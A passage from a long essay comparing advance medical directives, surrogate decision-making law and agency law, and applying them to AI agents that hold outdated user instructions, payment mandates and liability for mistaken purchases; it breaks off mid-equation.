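| Regional disciplinary board | Ambiguous | Arends was wrong to give her statements no weight, and should have tried to discuss the plan with her | Reprimand |
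| Central disciplinary board | Agreed with the regional board | Agreed, but noted how thoroughly Arends had investigated | Warning |
| District court | Clear enough if one interprets it sensibly | Arends had no duty to ask her to confirm it | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court | Doctors may look beyond the literal wording | Not automatically a withdrawal, but still relevant | Acquittal upheld, warning quashed |

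The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a patient's words or behaviour can rule out euthanasia if they show that her actual condition isn't the one she described in her request. On this view, which is close to Dworkin's, Mrs. Cornel's words "going too far" could not cancel the document, but they were evidence about whether it applied. The same must be true of her saying twenty times a day that she wanted to die. It is inconsistent to treat those statements as confirmation while dismissing her refusals as confusion, though both may reveal how she felt.

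The ruling gives less support to Dworkin on Margo, because Dutch law also requires unbearable suffering at the time, so a contented patient couldn't lawfully receive euthanasia however clear her earlier request. Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling largely because Mrs. Cornel's old values and present suffering pointed to the same decision. They also distinguish killing from letting die. They argue that forcing treatment on someone who refused it violates that person's autonomy, but declining to end a life doesn't, because nobody has a right to be killed.

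Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court reasoned badly because it relied on twenty-year-old parliamentary documents and never mentioned the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that only a deeply comatose patient is literally no longer able to express her will. In *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain that the criminal appeal was meant to clarify the law and couldn't have changed the outcome for Arends.

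The review committees relaxed their guidance that November, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). Cases based on a written directive are still rare. Buijsen counts 14 among the 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and there were six in 2022.

Many experts would give the present patient more say than the court did. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, de Boer, Coers and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of medical, ethical and legal specialists whether they agreed with a series of statements. Overall, 82 percent agreed that a wish to live, however inarticulate, must take precedence over a written euthanasia request. All nine medical experts agreed, but only four of the seven legal experts did. Some of the legal experts objected that this would make the written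 request meaningless. The panel also agreed that it isn't feasible to act on a directive like "if I have to go into a nursing home, I want euthanasia", which is roughly what Mrs. Cornel wrote.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some psychiatric patients want their earlier wish to overrule a later one. In a self-binding directive, a person tells clinicians to admit and treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. People also call these documents Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and to ignore his pleas for release.

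Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). According to a comparison by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an independent doctor must confirm that the person writing the directive has capacity, and the directive must specify when compulsory treatment should start, what it may involve and how long it may last. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which is slow for a document meant to stop a crisis early. In Germany, patients can't authorise compulsory treatment on terms they choose themselves. England and Wales have no specific law on these directives, but professionals can consider them when deciding whether to detain someone.

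In the largest survey of patients' views, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 932 people in the UK with bipolar disorder. Self-binding was a good idea according to 77 percent, while 10 percent rejected it and most of the others were undecided. Among the 463 supporters whose explanations the researchers analysed, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking. One person who already gives staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

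Of the 65 opponents who gave usable reasons, 26 thought the decisions they made while ill were still valid. One enjoyed being manic and found it productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would insist on treating it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been through compulsory detention (36 against 25 percent), so inexperience of detention doesn't seem to explain their support.

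The 77 percent is probably too high for all patients. Only about 6 percent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire. The question opened with "Some people think" that a self-binding statement is a good idea, and it referred to respecting a care plan but not to using force. Some people might have answered differently if it had described staff holding them down.

Scholten and colleagues compared this and other studies involving patients, relatives and professionals in the three countries. Supporters hoped to avoid debts, damaged relationships and shame. The worries were mostly practical, such as outdated instructions or pressure from relatives during drafting. Few people raised the philosophers' worry about personal identity.

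The hardest problem is timing. A self-binding directive is most useful at the first warning signs, but the person may still have capacity then, and Scholten and colleagues say that overruling a refusal made with capacity would be impermissible. Most of the patients in the UK survey seemed to assume the same. So even the strongest form of advance instruction in medicine, as its supporters usually defend it, takes effect only when the person loses capacity.

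These patients also have better grounds for an advance decision than Margo had. In the UK survey, 62 percent of those who explained their answers had been in hospital for their mental health. They knew what an episode was like and, unlike someone with advanced dementia, could rewrite the directive after recovering from the next one.

### A user who can still decide

The Lisbon traveller hasn't lost capacity, so his old rule about cheap fares can't overrule what he says today. If he asks for the direct flight, that is a new decision, and the agent should book it even if it has excellent evidence that he will regret the expense. In the same way, the competent Jehovah's Witness gets his transfusion even though he will be appalled tomorrow.

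The agent would be wrong to treat his request and his old rule as two pieces of evidence about a hidden preference. It would usually still follow the request, since what people ask for is good evidence of what they want. But if he had chosen the cheapest fare two hundred times, an agent that reasoned this way could decide that he didn't mean what he asked for.

An inferred present wish doesn't have that authority because, as Annoni argued about patients, even a correct prediction isn't a decision. The agent's conclusion that the user would rather fly direct can show that the old rule doesn't cover this trip, much as Dutch doctors may use a patient's behaviour to judge whether her written request applies. But that conclusion doesn't authorise the agent to spend another €300 of his employer's money.

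### Limits that users set against themselves

Suppose a woman tells her agent never to let her spend more than £50 a month on betting, whatever she says later. One evening she asks it to bet £200. She is sober and capable of making the decision, and she wants to win back what she has lost.

*The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* calls this precommitment, in which people create a barrier now because they don't trust their willpower later. The important difference from the Lisbon rule is that the gambler foresaw exactly this request and told the agent to refuse it, while the traveller never thought about a trip after back surgery.

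Dworkin would still let her bet, because he counts giving in to temptation as an exercise of autonomy, even when the person foresaw it, as his Witness did. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* likewise argues that Ulysses contracts suit people who expect their decision-making to be impaired. It rejects using them to stop recipients of animal organs from withdrawing consent to infection controls, because these recipients expect to remain competent.

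But if the agent lifts the limit as soon as she asks, the limit has no effect. As a reasonable compromise, she could choose in advance that any increase takes effect after 24 hours, which protects her from one bad evening and still lets her change her mind. The case for honouring the delay is stronger if the agent merely declines to place the bet, because she can still open the betting site herself and the agent isn't forcing anything on her. Locking her out of her bank account would be much closer to tying her to the mast, and would need a stronger justification.

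### Drink, pressure and dementia

Intoxication is the everyday case most like a psychiatric episode, since it is temporary and the person can judge the results the next day. A drunk user who orders a £3,000 holiday at two in the morning may lack capacity for that decision, but the agent can only guess. Her typing errors might come from drink or from typing on a moving bus. Psychiatrists find it difficult to assess capacity even in a person they know, and an agent that overruled users whenever they seemed impaired would also overrule many who were only tired. It is safer to let users set a rule whose conditions software can check, such as delaying until morning any purchase above £500 made after midnight.

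When other people pressure a user, neither the earlier wish nor the present one may be the user's own. An old limit on bank transfers can protect a man while a fraudster on the phone tells him what to type. But a controlling partner may have dictated that limit, and the man's request to remove it may be his own choice. In the UK survey, one opponent of self-binding directives feared being committed forever to a plan because their family was "very controlling". Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted or neutral person when someone writes a directive. For an agent, a neutral person is the better choice when the trusted one may be the source of the pressure.

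Dementia is the hardest case, because it can turn a capable user into someone like Margo while the agent keeps running. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian has told her agent to order only vegetarian food. Years later, with moderate dementia, she asks for ham and enjoys it. Dworkin would stress what vegetarianism meant in her life, Dresser would stress her pleasure, and Jaworska would ask whether she still cares about animals. None of them would leave the decision to a shopping agent. She may also still have the capacity to choose her lunch, even if she can no longer manage her investments.

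The agent shouldn't decide for itself that she has lost capacity and start enforcing her old instructions. Nor should it obey every new request, since a confused user is easy to defraud. Software that learns from behaviour would also record her mistakes as new tastes, and an agent that pays the bills on time may keep her family from noticing early signs of confusion. While she is well, she could name someone for the agent to contact if her requests become very unusual, and say what that person may see and change. That person could arrange a proper assessment of her capacity. If she can no longer make some decisions, a human surrogate should make them for her.

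## Legal tests for whether a recorded instruction still applies

Doctors have to decide whether an old written refusal of treatment still applies, even though philosophers disagree about how much weight Margo's earlier wishes should carry. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives doctors questions to answer, most of which also make sense for an instruction to an AI agent.

The Act covers what it calls advance decisions, which are living wills that refuse treatment. An adult with capacity can state in everyday language which treatment she doesn't want and, if she likes, in what circumstances. Kitzinger (2025) explains that if the decision is valid and applicable, giving her the treatment is as unlawful as it would be if she refused it today. A request for treatment has no such force. Coggon (2016), in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, points out that even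 a patient with capacity has no absolute right to demand treatment.

### The English tests in order

A doctor with an advance decision in front of her has to ask:

1. Can the patient make this decision now? If so, the document doesn't apply.
2. Did she withdraw it while she had capacity? She needn't have done so in writing.
3. Has she since given someone a power of attorney that covers the same treatment?
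4. Has she "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision?
5. Is this the treatment she refused, and are the circumstances she specified present?
6. Are there reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which she didn't anticipate and which would have affected her decision?
7. If the treatment could keep her alive, did she state that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk, in a document that she signed and a witness also signed?

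If the woman with pneumonia is in an English hospital, her one line about ventilators doesn't bind the doctors unless the form also has the statement about risk to life and a witness's signature. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns practitioners that such omissions can lead a court to override views that seem clear and strongly held.

If the form passes that test, the daughter's account matters because it suggests that her mother never anticipated a treatable pneumonia. The doctors also need grounds to think that anticipating it would have affected the mother's decision, and relatives get predictions of this kind wrong about a third of the time. The Act makes this requirement easier to meet because the grounds need only be reasonable and because "affected", read literally, means less than reversed.

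When it is unclear whether an advance decision applies, the law generally favours treatment. Doctors who treat a patient against her advance decision are liable only if they were satisfied that a valid and applicable one existed, while doctors who withhold treatment are protected if they reasonably believed that one did. Doctors may also keep the patient alive while a court considers the matter. The legal scholar Orlando criticises the Act for having no clear presumption that an advance decision is valid and applicable, and wants Parliament to reform it.

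### A refusal that lapsed

*HE v NHS Trust A* (2003) shows how conduct can end a refusal. The High Court decided the case before the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which mostly put existing case law into statute, according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* to the Act. The patient was a 24-year-old Jehovah's Witness who had signed a refusal of blood two years earlier that was to stand until she revoked it in writing. She then became engaged to a Muslim man, promised to convert and stopped attending her congregation's meetings. When she became critically ill and could no longer speak for herself, her father asked the court to allow a transfusion.

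Mr Justice Munby allowed it. He held that the refusal had rested on her faith and had lapsed when she gave up that faith. The clause requiring written revocation had no force, because people can't bind themselves in advance to a particular way of changing their minds. He also held that anyone who relies on an advance refusal must prove it still stands.

The law is less clear when a person acts inconsistently with an advance decision after losing capacity than when she does so while she still has it, for example by changing her religion. A patient with dementia who once refused blood may now say she would like a transfusion. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires capacity for a withdrawal but doesn't mention it in the test for inconsistent conduct. In a 2021 case, Mr Justice Poole read that test as covering behaviour after the loss of capacity. Stone (2023) objects in *I think Mr Justice Poole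 must be wrong in his interpretation*, a post on a campaigners' forum, that this defeats the purpose of an advance decision, which is to settle the matter while one still can. Christie (2019) had already called for greater clarity in the law in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*.

The objection has some force, because if any contrary behaviour counted, an advance decision would be least reliable for dementia, the condition many people write one for. But the word "clearly" limits which behaviour counts, and Parliament could easily have repeated the capacity requirement if it had wanted it to apply here.

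### When no binding decision applies

A document that fails one of the tests is still evidence of the patient's wishes. Under section 4 of the Act, doctors must then act in the patient's best interests and consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* (Fritz, 2016) quotes Lady Hale, who explained in the Supreme Court case *Aintree v James* that decision-makers should put themselves in the patient's place and ask what her attitude to the treatment would be. Fritz concludes that best interests, properly understood, includes substituted judgment.

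Coggon gives the example of Mrs Ahsan, a Muslim woman in a vegetative state whose family wanted her cared for at home in accordance with Islamic values. She would never be aware of the difference and had never expressed a view on the question. The judge still held that her values affected what was in her best interests, and agreed with the family.

Some judges have not gone as far. In two influential rulings, judges refused to let such a patient's values settle the matter because they thought this would turn best interests into substituted judgment. Coggon criticises these rulings and thinks the patient's values should carry the same weight as those of a patient with capacity.

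Section 4 has no rule for a conflict between past and present wishes. Coggon thinks the weight of legal argument favours Margo's present values, partly because courts lean towards preserving life when unsure. This view is closer to Dresser's position than to Dworkin's, and it differs from the Dutch ruling on Mrs. Cornel, though that case concerned killing rather than withholding treatment.

### German law and the UN standard

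German law has made living wills binding since 2009. A living will must be in writing but needs no witness, and patients can use it to consent to treatment as well as refuse it. The patient's representative checks whether the instructions fit the patient's current life and treatment situation. If they do, the representative must carry them out, whatever the type or stage of the illness. If they don't, the representative must work out the patient's presumed will from concrete evidence, such as earlier remarks and religious or personal values. This is a form of substituted judgment, whereas under the English Act doctors must then act in the patient's best interests.

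German courts are stricter about wording. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that a request for no "life-prolonging measures" was too vague on its own, and that a directive needed to name particular treatments or describe the illnesses or situations it covers. A patient can revoke a directive informally at any time, but as in England, lawyers disagree about whether the patient needs capacity to do so.

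The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) has led to a more radical standard. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention rejected the best interests test for adults. It says the people around a patient should first help her express what she wants. If they still can't tell after significant efforts, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee also thinks the patient should decide when her directive takes effect, without an assessment of her capacity. Its comments don't bind national courts, and England has kept both the best interests test and the capacity test.

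The UN standard rules out deciding by a stranger's view of what is good for the patient, but it doesn't resolve conflicts among her own wishes. Margo's form may express her will, while her enjoyment of life shows her preferences. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that "will" should mean a person's deeply held and fairly stable values, and that it should take priority over passing preferences. Read that way, the standard could support Dworkin's position. Many disability advocates would find that alarming, since it again lets other people overrule what she says now.

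### What a human agent may assume

The law of agency is a closer legal parallel to instructing an AI agent. It governs people, such as brokers, who act for someone else, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the American rules, which come mostly from court decisions. An agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action. An old instruction therefore matters because of what it gives the agent reason to believe when acting.

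Authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has revoked it, or when new circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A human assistant who had seen the surgery in the Lisbon traveller's calendar should at least doubt that he still wanted to spend the night on a bench.

This rule is broader than the English test of unforeseen circumstances, which depends on whether something the patient didn't anticipate would have affected her original decision. If the traveller had stopped caring about money, nothing unforeseen would have happened, but an assistant with good reason to know this would still lose the authority to book the cheap flight.

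Losing that authority doesn't authorize the assistant to spend more. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an agent who probably had implied authority to use an expensive courier because the matter was urgent and the principal had given no direction about how to send the parcel. The traveller, however, had given a direction, and the assistant's doubt about it is a reason to contact him.

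Losing capacity brings a person's advance decision into effect, but under agency law it can end her agent's authority. Ordinary authority ends once the agent knows that the principal has permanently lost capacity or that a court has found her to lack it. To prevent this, the principal needs a written document that preserves the authority, such as a lasting power of attorney. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a user's standing permissions would lapse at the point where her living will took effect.

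### When the agent is software

Whether agency law applies to AI agents is unsettled. Agency requires both sides to agree, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software doesn't agree to be under anyone's control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents in the legal sense, but scholars disagree about whether the doctrine should extend to them. One critic thinks extending it would needlessly complicate the law's response to unexpected actions by algorithms. *Governing AI Agents* suggests, as a possible compromise, that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

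Even if courts did apply it, they would have to decide what it means for software to "reasonably believe" something. They could ask what a sensible human assistant would have concluded from the same records. Many current systems would fail that test. In the STALE experiments, for example, LightMem often retrieved the message that made an old preference obsolete and then ignored it. Courts would also need a rule about notice, because an agent may store an email about surgery and never retrieve it, whereas a human who has read the email knows about the surgery. If stored information didn't count as notice, a developer could benefit from building an agent that often fails to retrieve it.

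Another gap is the duty to compensate the principal. A human agent may have this duty if she acts outside her authority, but software has no money to pay with. Someone would have to decide whether the developer takes on the duty, and most current disputes about mistaken purchases are ultimately about this question.

### How a payment mandate records consent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one version of the signed mandates that payment companies are developing. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to an industry standards body (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Its checkout mandate, which the shop verifies, covers what the agent may buy, and its payment mandate covers how the agent may pay.

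AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, describes two ways for a user to approve a purchase. If she is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. If she will be absent, she approves an "open" mandate, a set of limits within which the agent may complete a purchase later. Both approvals must happen on a screen that ordinary software controls, because a language model might misstate what she is agreeing to.

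According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open mandate can restrict the shops, the items, the price, the payment date and how often the agent can reuse the mandate. Ordinary software then checks the purchase against each limit, and must reject the purchase if the mandate contains a limit the software doesn't recognise. An earlier AP2 format could simply record a wish for "some cool red shoes in my size", with an expiry time. The newer format is easier to enforce but requires the user to anticipate more, much as longer living wills did.

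Expiry is optional, but the specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. In the documentation's example of buying a pair of trainers, the mandate lasts one hour. A limit that short would prevent most purchases based on outdated instructions, but people also want agents to handle repeat orders, and another example allows up to twelve monthly payments. The documentation advises developers to limit how long mandates last, notify users and let them manage active mandates.

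AP2 therefore has close equivalents of the questions in English law about whether the treatment and circumstances match. Its standard limits don't cover unforeseen circumstances. Developers can define new limits, but each needs a procedure that software can follow, and it is hard to write one for "unless something has happened that would change my mind".

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, argues that AP2 shows how companies could share evidence but doesn't decide who bears a loss. The specification doesn't cover dispute resolution or how long companies must keep the records. According to its documentation, a card network would compare the signed mandate with the disputed purchase and use the result to help assign responsibility.

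At present the user often bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken payment. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent did something she never intended. The bank may be responsible if she had told it that she had revoked permission, or if it broke its own security procedures. Goodwin thinks disputes between users and the companies that run the agents are more uncertain. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (October 2026) reports that several large banks gave a similar warning about purchases in which an authorised AI misunderstood its user. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that in the UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer gave informed consent in the form agreed with the payment provider. It advises retailers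 to cover AI purchases in their terms.

Contract law offers little help. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes an American rule that lets someone out of a contract made by mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and materially harm her, and she must not have taken on the risk of it. Either the seller must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. A shop that receives an ordinary order has no reason to suspect that the instruction behind it is out of date.

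The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel objects that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records. Such a chain would help a user whose agent disobeyed her, but it could hurt a user whose agent followed an outdated instruction, because it would prove that she had authorised the purchase.

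### A stale order for dog food

Suppose a woman in Leeds tells her agent in January to order a particular dog food from one shop every month for a year, as long as it costs under £60. In June a vet finds that her dog has kidney disease and prescribes a special diet. When the July order is due, the vet's letter is in her email, which the agent can read, and she has bought one bag of the prescribed food herself.

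| English test | The July order |
|---|---|
| Can she decide now? | Yes, so the instruction would have no independent force and the agent should ask her. Suppose, though, that she is on a long flight and the order closes today. |
| Has she withdrawn the instruction? | No, although a spoken remark to the agent would have been enough. |
| Has she given someone else authority over it? | No. |
| Has she acted in a clearly inconsistent way? | Perhaps. One bag of different food could be a trial. |
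| Do the item and circumstances match? | Yes. The food, shop and price are all as she specified. |
| Has something unforeseen happened that would have affected her decision? | Yes. She set up the order for a healthy dog. |

The formal requirements for life-sustaining treatment don't apply in her case. Her instruction no longer applies because of the diagnosis, so the agent shouldn't treat it as binding. A human assistant who had read the vet's letter would reach the same result under American agency law. Neither set of rules would authorise the agent to order the prescription food instead, though section 4's approach would have it consider that she wants her dog to be well.

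If she had recorded the January instruction as an AP2 payment mandate for one shop, with a £60 maximum and twelve monthly payments, the July order would meet every limit and the payment would go through. If she disputed it, the shop could produce the mandate with her signature on it, and she could probably get her money back only if the shop accepted returns.

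## How much discretion people want to give a surrogate or an agent

Under both English and American rules, the Leeds woman's agent could not buy the prescription dog food instead of the usual brand. She could have allowed the switch in January by adding one sentence telling the agent to change foods if her vet advised it. Researchers call the freedom to depart from recorded instructions "leeway", and since the early 1990s they have asked patients how much they want to give.

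### How strictly patients want their directives followed

Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992), in *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?*, asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39 percent would give no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot, and 31 percent complete leeway.

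Seventy percent of the patients chose one of the two extremes. A hospital that follows every directive to the letter would be stricter than the 31 percent who chose full leeway wanted, and one that treats every directive as advice would be far too loose for the 39 percent who chose none. The question favoured leeway by assuming that overriding the directive would be best for the patient, and the 39 percent still said no. Sehgal and colleagues recommended that directives ask people how strictly to follow them. The older patients and surrogates in *ACP perspective from patients and family* (2022) gave similar advice, and added that people should tell the rest of the family what they want, to prevent conflict.

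Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked 503 Americans aged 50 or over whether they would want to join four kinds of dementia research after losing capacity. They also asked how much leeway participants would give a close relative "to go against your preference". Between 57 and 71 percent would give at least some leeway, depending on the research. Most of these chose "some leeway", which the researchers hadn't defined, and only 9 to 16 percent chose "complete".

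Of those who wanted to take part, 74 to 81 percent would let a relative keep them out, but only 36 to 43 percent of those who didn't want to take part would let a relative enrol them. A user might similarly be happy for an agent to hold back a purchase, but not to buy something else.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people would give less leeway after deliberating. They randomly assigned some participants to a day of expert talks and group discussion, and this group's willingness to give leeway either held steady or rose compared with a control group. A month later, 71 percent would give leeway even for the riskiest study, an early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery. Only 29 percent of the eligible people contacted had agreed to take part, so participants may have been unusually open to persuasion. Those who gave leeway mostly said their relative would have better information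 when the time came. Those who refused tended to say that choices about their own fate were theirs to make, an objection that would still apply if the relative were better informed.

Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *How would terminally ill patients have others make decisions for them*, interviewed 147 terminally ill patients with cancer, heart failure or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Most wanted decisions to combine their own wishes with their loved ones' judgment, with slightly more weight on their own wishes. Older patients wanted to rely more on others, while women and college graduates wanted more independence. The group's average view of how much to rely on loved ones didn't change significantly over six months, but only 57 percent of patients chose the same degree of control after three months as they had at the start. An instruction about how much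 discretion to give can therefore become outdated like any other, though some of those changes were probably noise.

How much people want to leave to a surrogate also varies by culture. According to the review *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, most older Korean and Japanese adults would rather leave medical decisions to their families than decide alone, while Western patients tend to prefer deciding for themselves or sharing the decision.

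### Why accuracy isn't the only test of a surrogate

Many patients don't want their surrogates to follow their earlier answers strictly, or at all. Researchers assume that patients do want this when they score surrogates by how well they predict those answers. If the woman with pneumonia had told her daughter to do whatever seemed best at the time, the daughter could choose the ventilator against her mother's old answer and still be doing what her mother asked.

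A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Relatives predict wrongly about 32 percent of the time. If they are wrong equally often about strict and relaxed patients, and 39 percent of patients allow no leeway, then

0.32 × 0.39 ≈ 0.12

so about one patient in eight would have a surrogate who is wrong and has no permission to depart from the patient's wishes. That is much less alarming than one in three.

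The leeway that Sehgal's patients gave doesn't excuse a surrogate's wrong predictions. These patients were giving permission to override their instructions deliberately, for their own good. A son who wrongly believes that his father wanted dialysis isn't using that permission, because he thinks he is following instructions. Even a patient who gives complete leeway presumably wants the surrogate to know what she is departing from. For the 39 percent who gave no leeway, the largest of the four groups, a wrong prediction is a failure. Accuracy matters most for these patients, and a surrogate can't identify them unless somebody has asked how much leeway they want to give.

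Patients also want things that accuracy tests don't measure. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, surveyed 1,169 hospital patients about the goals of such decisions. Asked for the most important one, 38.8 percent chose getting the treatments they wanted or avoiding those they didn't, 20.0 percent chose minimising stress or financial burden on their family, and 14.6 percent chose having their family help to decide. Another 25.0 percent didn't single out any goal. Most respondents rated six of the eight goals as important, but some would probably accept a slightly less accurate decision to keep their children from falling out.

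Of the answers physicians have given to this problem, substituted interests comes closest to what Kim's participants described. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains that Sulmasy and Snyder would have the surrogate tell clinicians about the patient's values and known preferences, then work out with them what serves the patient's real interests now. This uses what relatives know without making them guess how the patient would answer a question the patient never considered. But it is much harder to check, because a daughter can sincerely describe her own wishes as her mother's real interests, and there is no answer to compare them with.

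### What surrogates put first

Surrogates already take a good deal of leeway, whether or not the patient gave it. In *How Surrogates Decide*, Devnani, Slaven and colleagues surveyed 362 surrogates of hospital patients aged 65 or over in Indiana. The surrogates had made real decisions about life-prolonging treatment, medical procedures or where the patient would go after leaving hospital. They rated 16 principles and then picked the one that had mattered most.

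| Principle | Picked as most important | Rated extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's pain and suffering | 21.0% | 67.4% |
| Improving the patient's health | 18.8% | 66.3% |
| The patient's best interests | 18.5% | 66.0% |
| Trying everything possible to save the patient | 14.4% | 46.4% |
| What the patient would have wanted, based on past wishes | 12.2% | 54.7% |
| What the patient asked for in an advance directive | 4.1% | 31.2% |
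| The medical facts | 3.6% | 58.8% |
| What the patient currently said they wanted | 2.5% | 26.5% |
| The patient's religious or spiritual beliefs | 1.9% | 28.7% |

Devnani and colleagues classed only 21 percent of surrogates as putting the patient's preferences first and nearly all the rest as putting well-being first, the reverse of the standard ranking. The reversal looks less drastic given that more than half the surrogates rated the patient's past wishes as extremely important, and the average surrogate gave that rating to six principles. The two categories also overlap, since a surrogate may focus on pain because the patient always dreaded it.

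Surrogates who reported a living will were only modestly more likely to put the patient's preferences first (27 percent, compared with 16 percent of the others). The Japanese surrogates in *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* also most often based their decisions on the patient's suffering.

Only four of the Indiana surrogates gave top priority to a principle not listed in the table, such as cost, their own religious beliefs or the burden on the family. Yet a fifth of Rid's patients cared most about sparing their families stress or expense. Some surrogates may have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they had thought about money. Others may be more protective than the patient would like. Kim's participants showed the same protectiveness. They were more willing to enter each of the four research studies themselves than to enrol someone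 they loved.

### What people want from AI agents

Surveys about AI agents tend to ask when the agent should check with its user. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* surveyed more than a thousand people around the world. In high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission, even if this makes them slower. Three-quarters of respondents who used AI daily at work thought automatic refunds for its financial mistakes were very important, and 94 percent wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

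Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, covered a wider range of tasks. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to rate nine tasks each, drawn from 45 tasks across nine areas of life and work. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answer was none in 16 percent of cases, a little in 18 percent, a moderate amount in 26 percent, a lot in 26 percent and all of it in 15 percent.

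These answers cluster in the middle, unlike those of the dialysis patients. The two questions aren't equivalent, because handing over work is different from handing over the right to override an instruction. Opinion also varied by subject. For travel, 21 percent of answers were for handing over the whole task and 10 percent for handing over none of it. For mental health and emotional support, the figures were 10 and 32 percent. The split was most even for personal finance, at 17 and 19 percent.

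Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the agent was strongly associated with wanting it to do more, even after they adjusted for other factors. Concern about privacy had no clear independent association with how much people wanted the agent to do. On average, respondents trusted a human worker about as much as a team of human and AI, and they trusted both more than an AI agent alone.

Participants also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and present it as a common wish, but participants explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for themselves in only 8.8 percent of the written answers. They asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0 percent. Perhaps many people took approval for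 granted, since most respondents in the other survey wanted it when asked directly. A developer still shouldn't treat a user's silence about approval as permission to act without it.

Most respondents in both surveys had little experience using the agents they were asked about. People who say they want to be asked may feel differently after dozens of requests, and Meta's executives reasonably argue that users start to approve requests by reflex.

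In the workshops described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, fifteen people in Singapore, all over 40, trained an AI proxy to make decisions about CPR on their behalf. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. Participants and proxy agreed on 86.7 percent of decisions, or 65 of 75 if everyone completed all five scenarios.

Despite this agreement, participants didn't want to hand over the decision entirely. They imagined the AI helping them put their wishes into words, teaching them through simulated scenarios, defending their wishes in a family conflict, or acting as their proxy with a human signing off. A patient who needs a proxy can't sign off, so this last arrangement still requires a surrogate or a doctor. But six of the 15 couldn't name a person they would trust as a surrogate. For them, the realistic alternative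 to an AI proxy may be a public guardian who has never met them. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who appoint a chatbot outright to make their medical decisions, and calls for the law to settle the status of such an appointment.

### Delegates and trustees

A surrogate or agent with no leeway is what political theorists call a delegate, and one with complete leeway is a trustee. In politics, a delegate votes as the constituents would, and a trustee votes for what the trustee judges to be good for them. The politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them.

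Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models take each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. One version of the test then combined the six scores as

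U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

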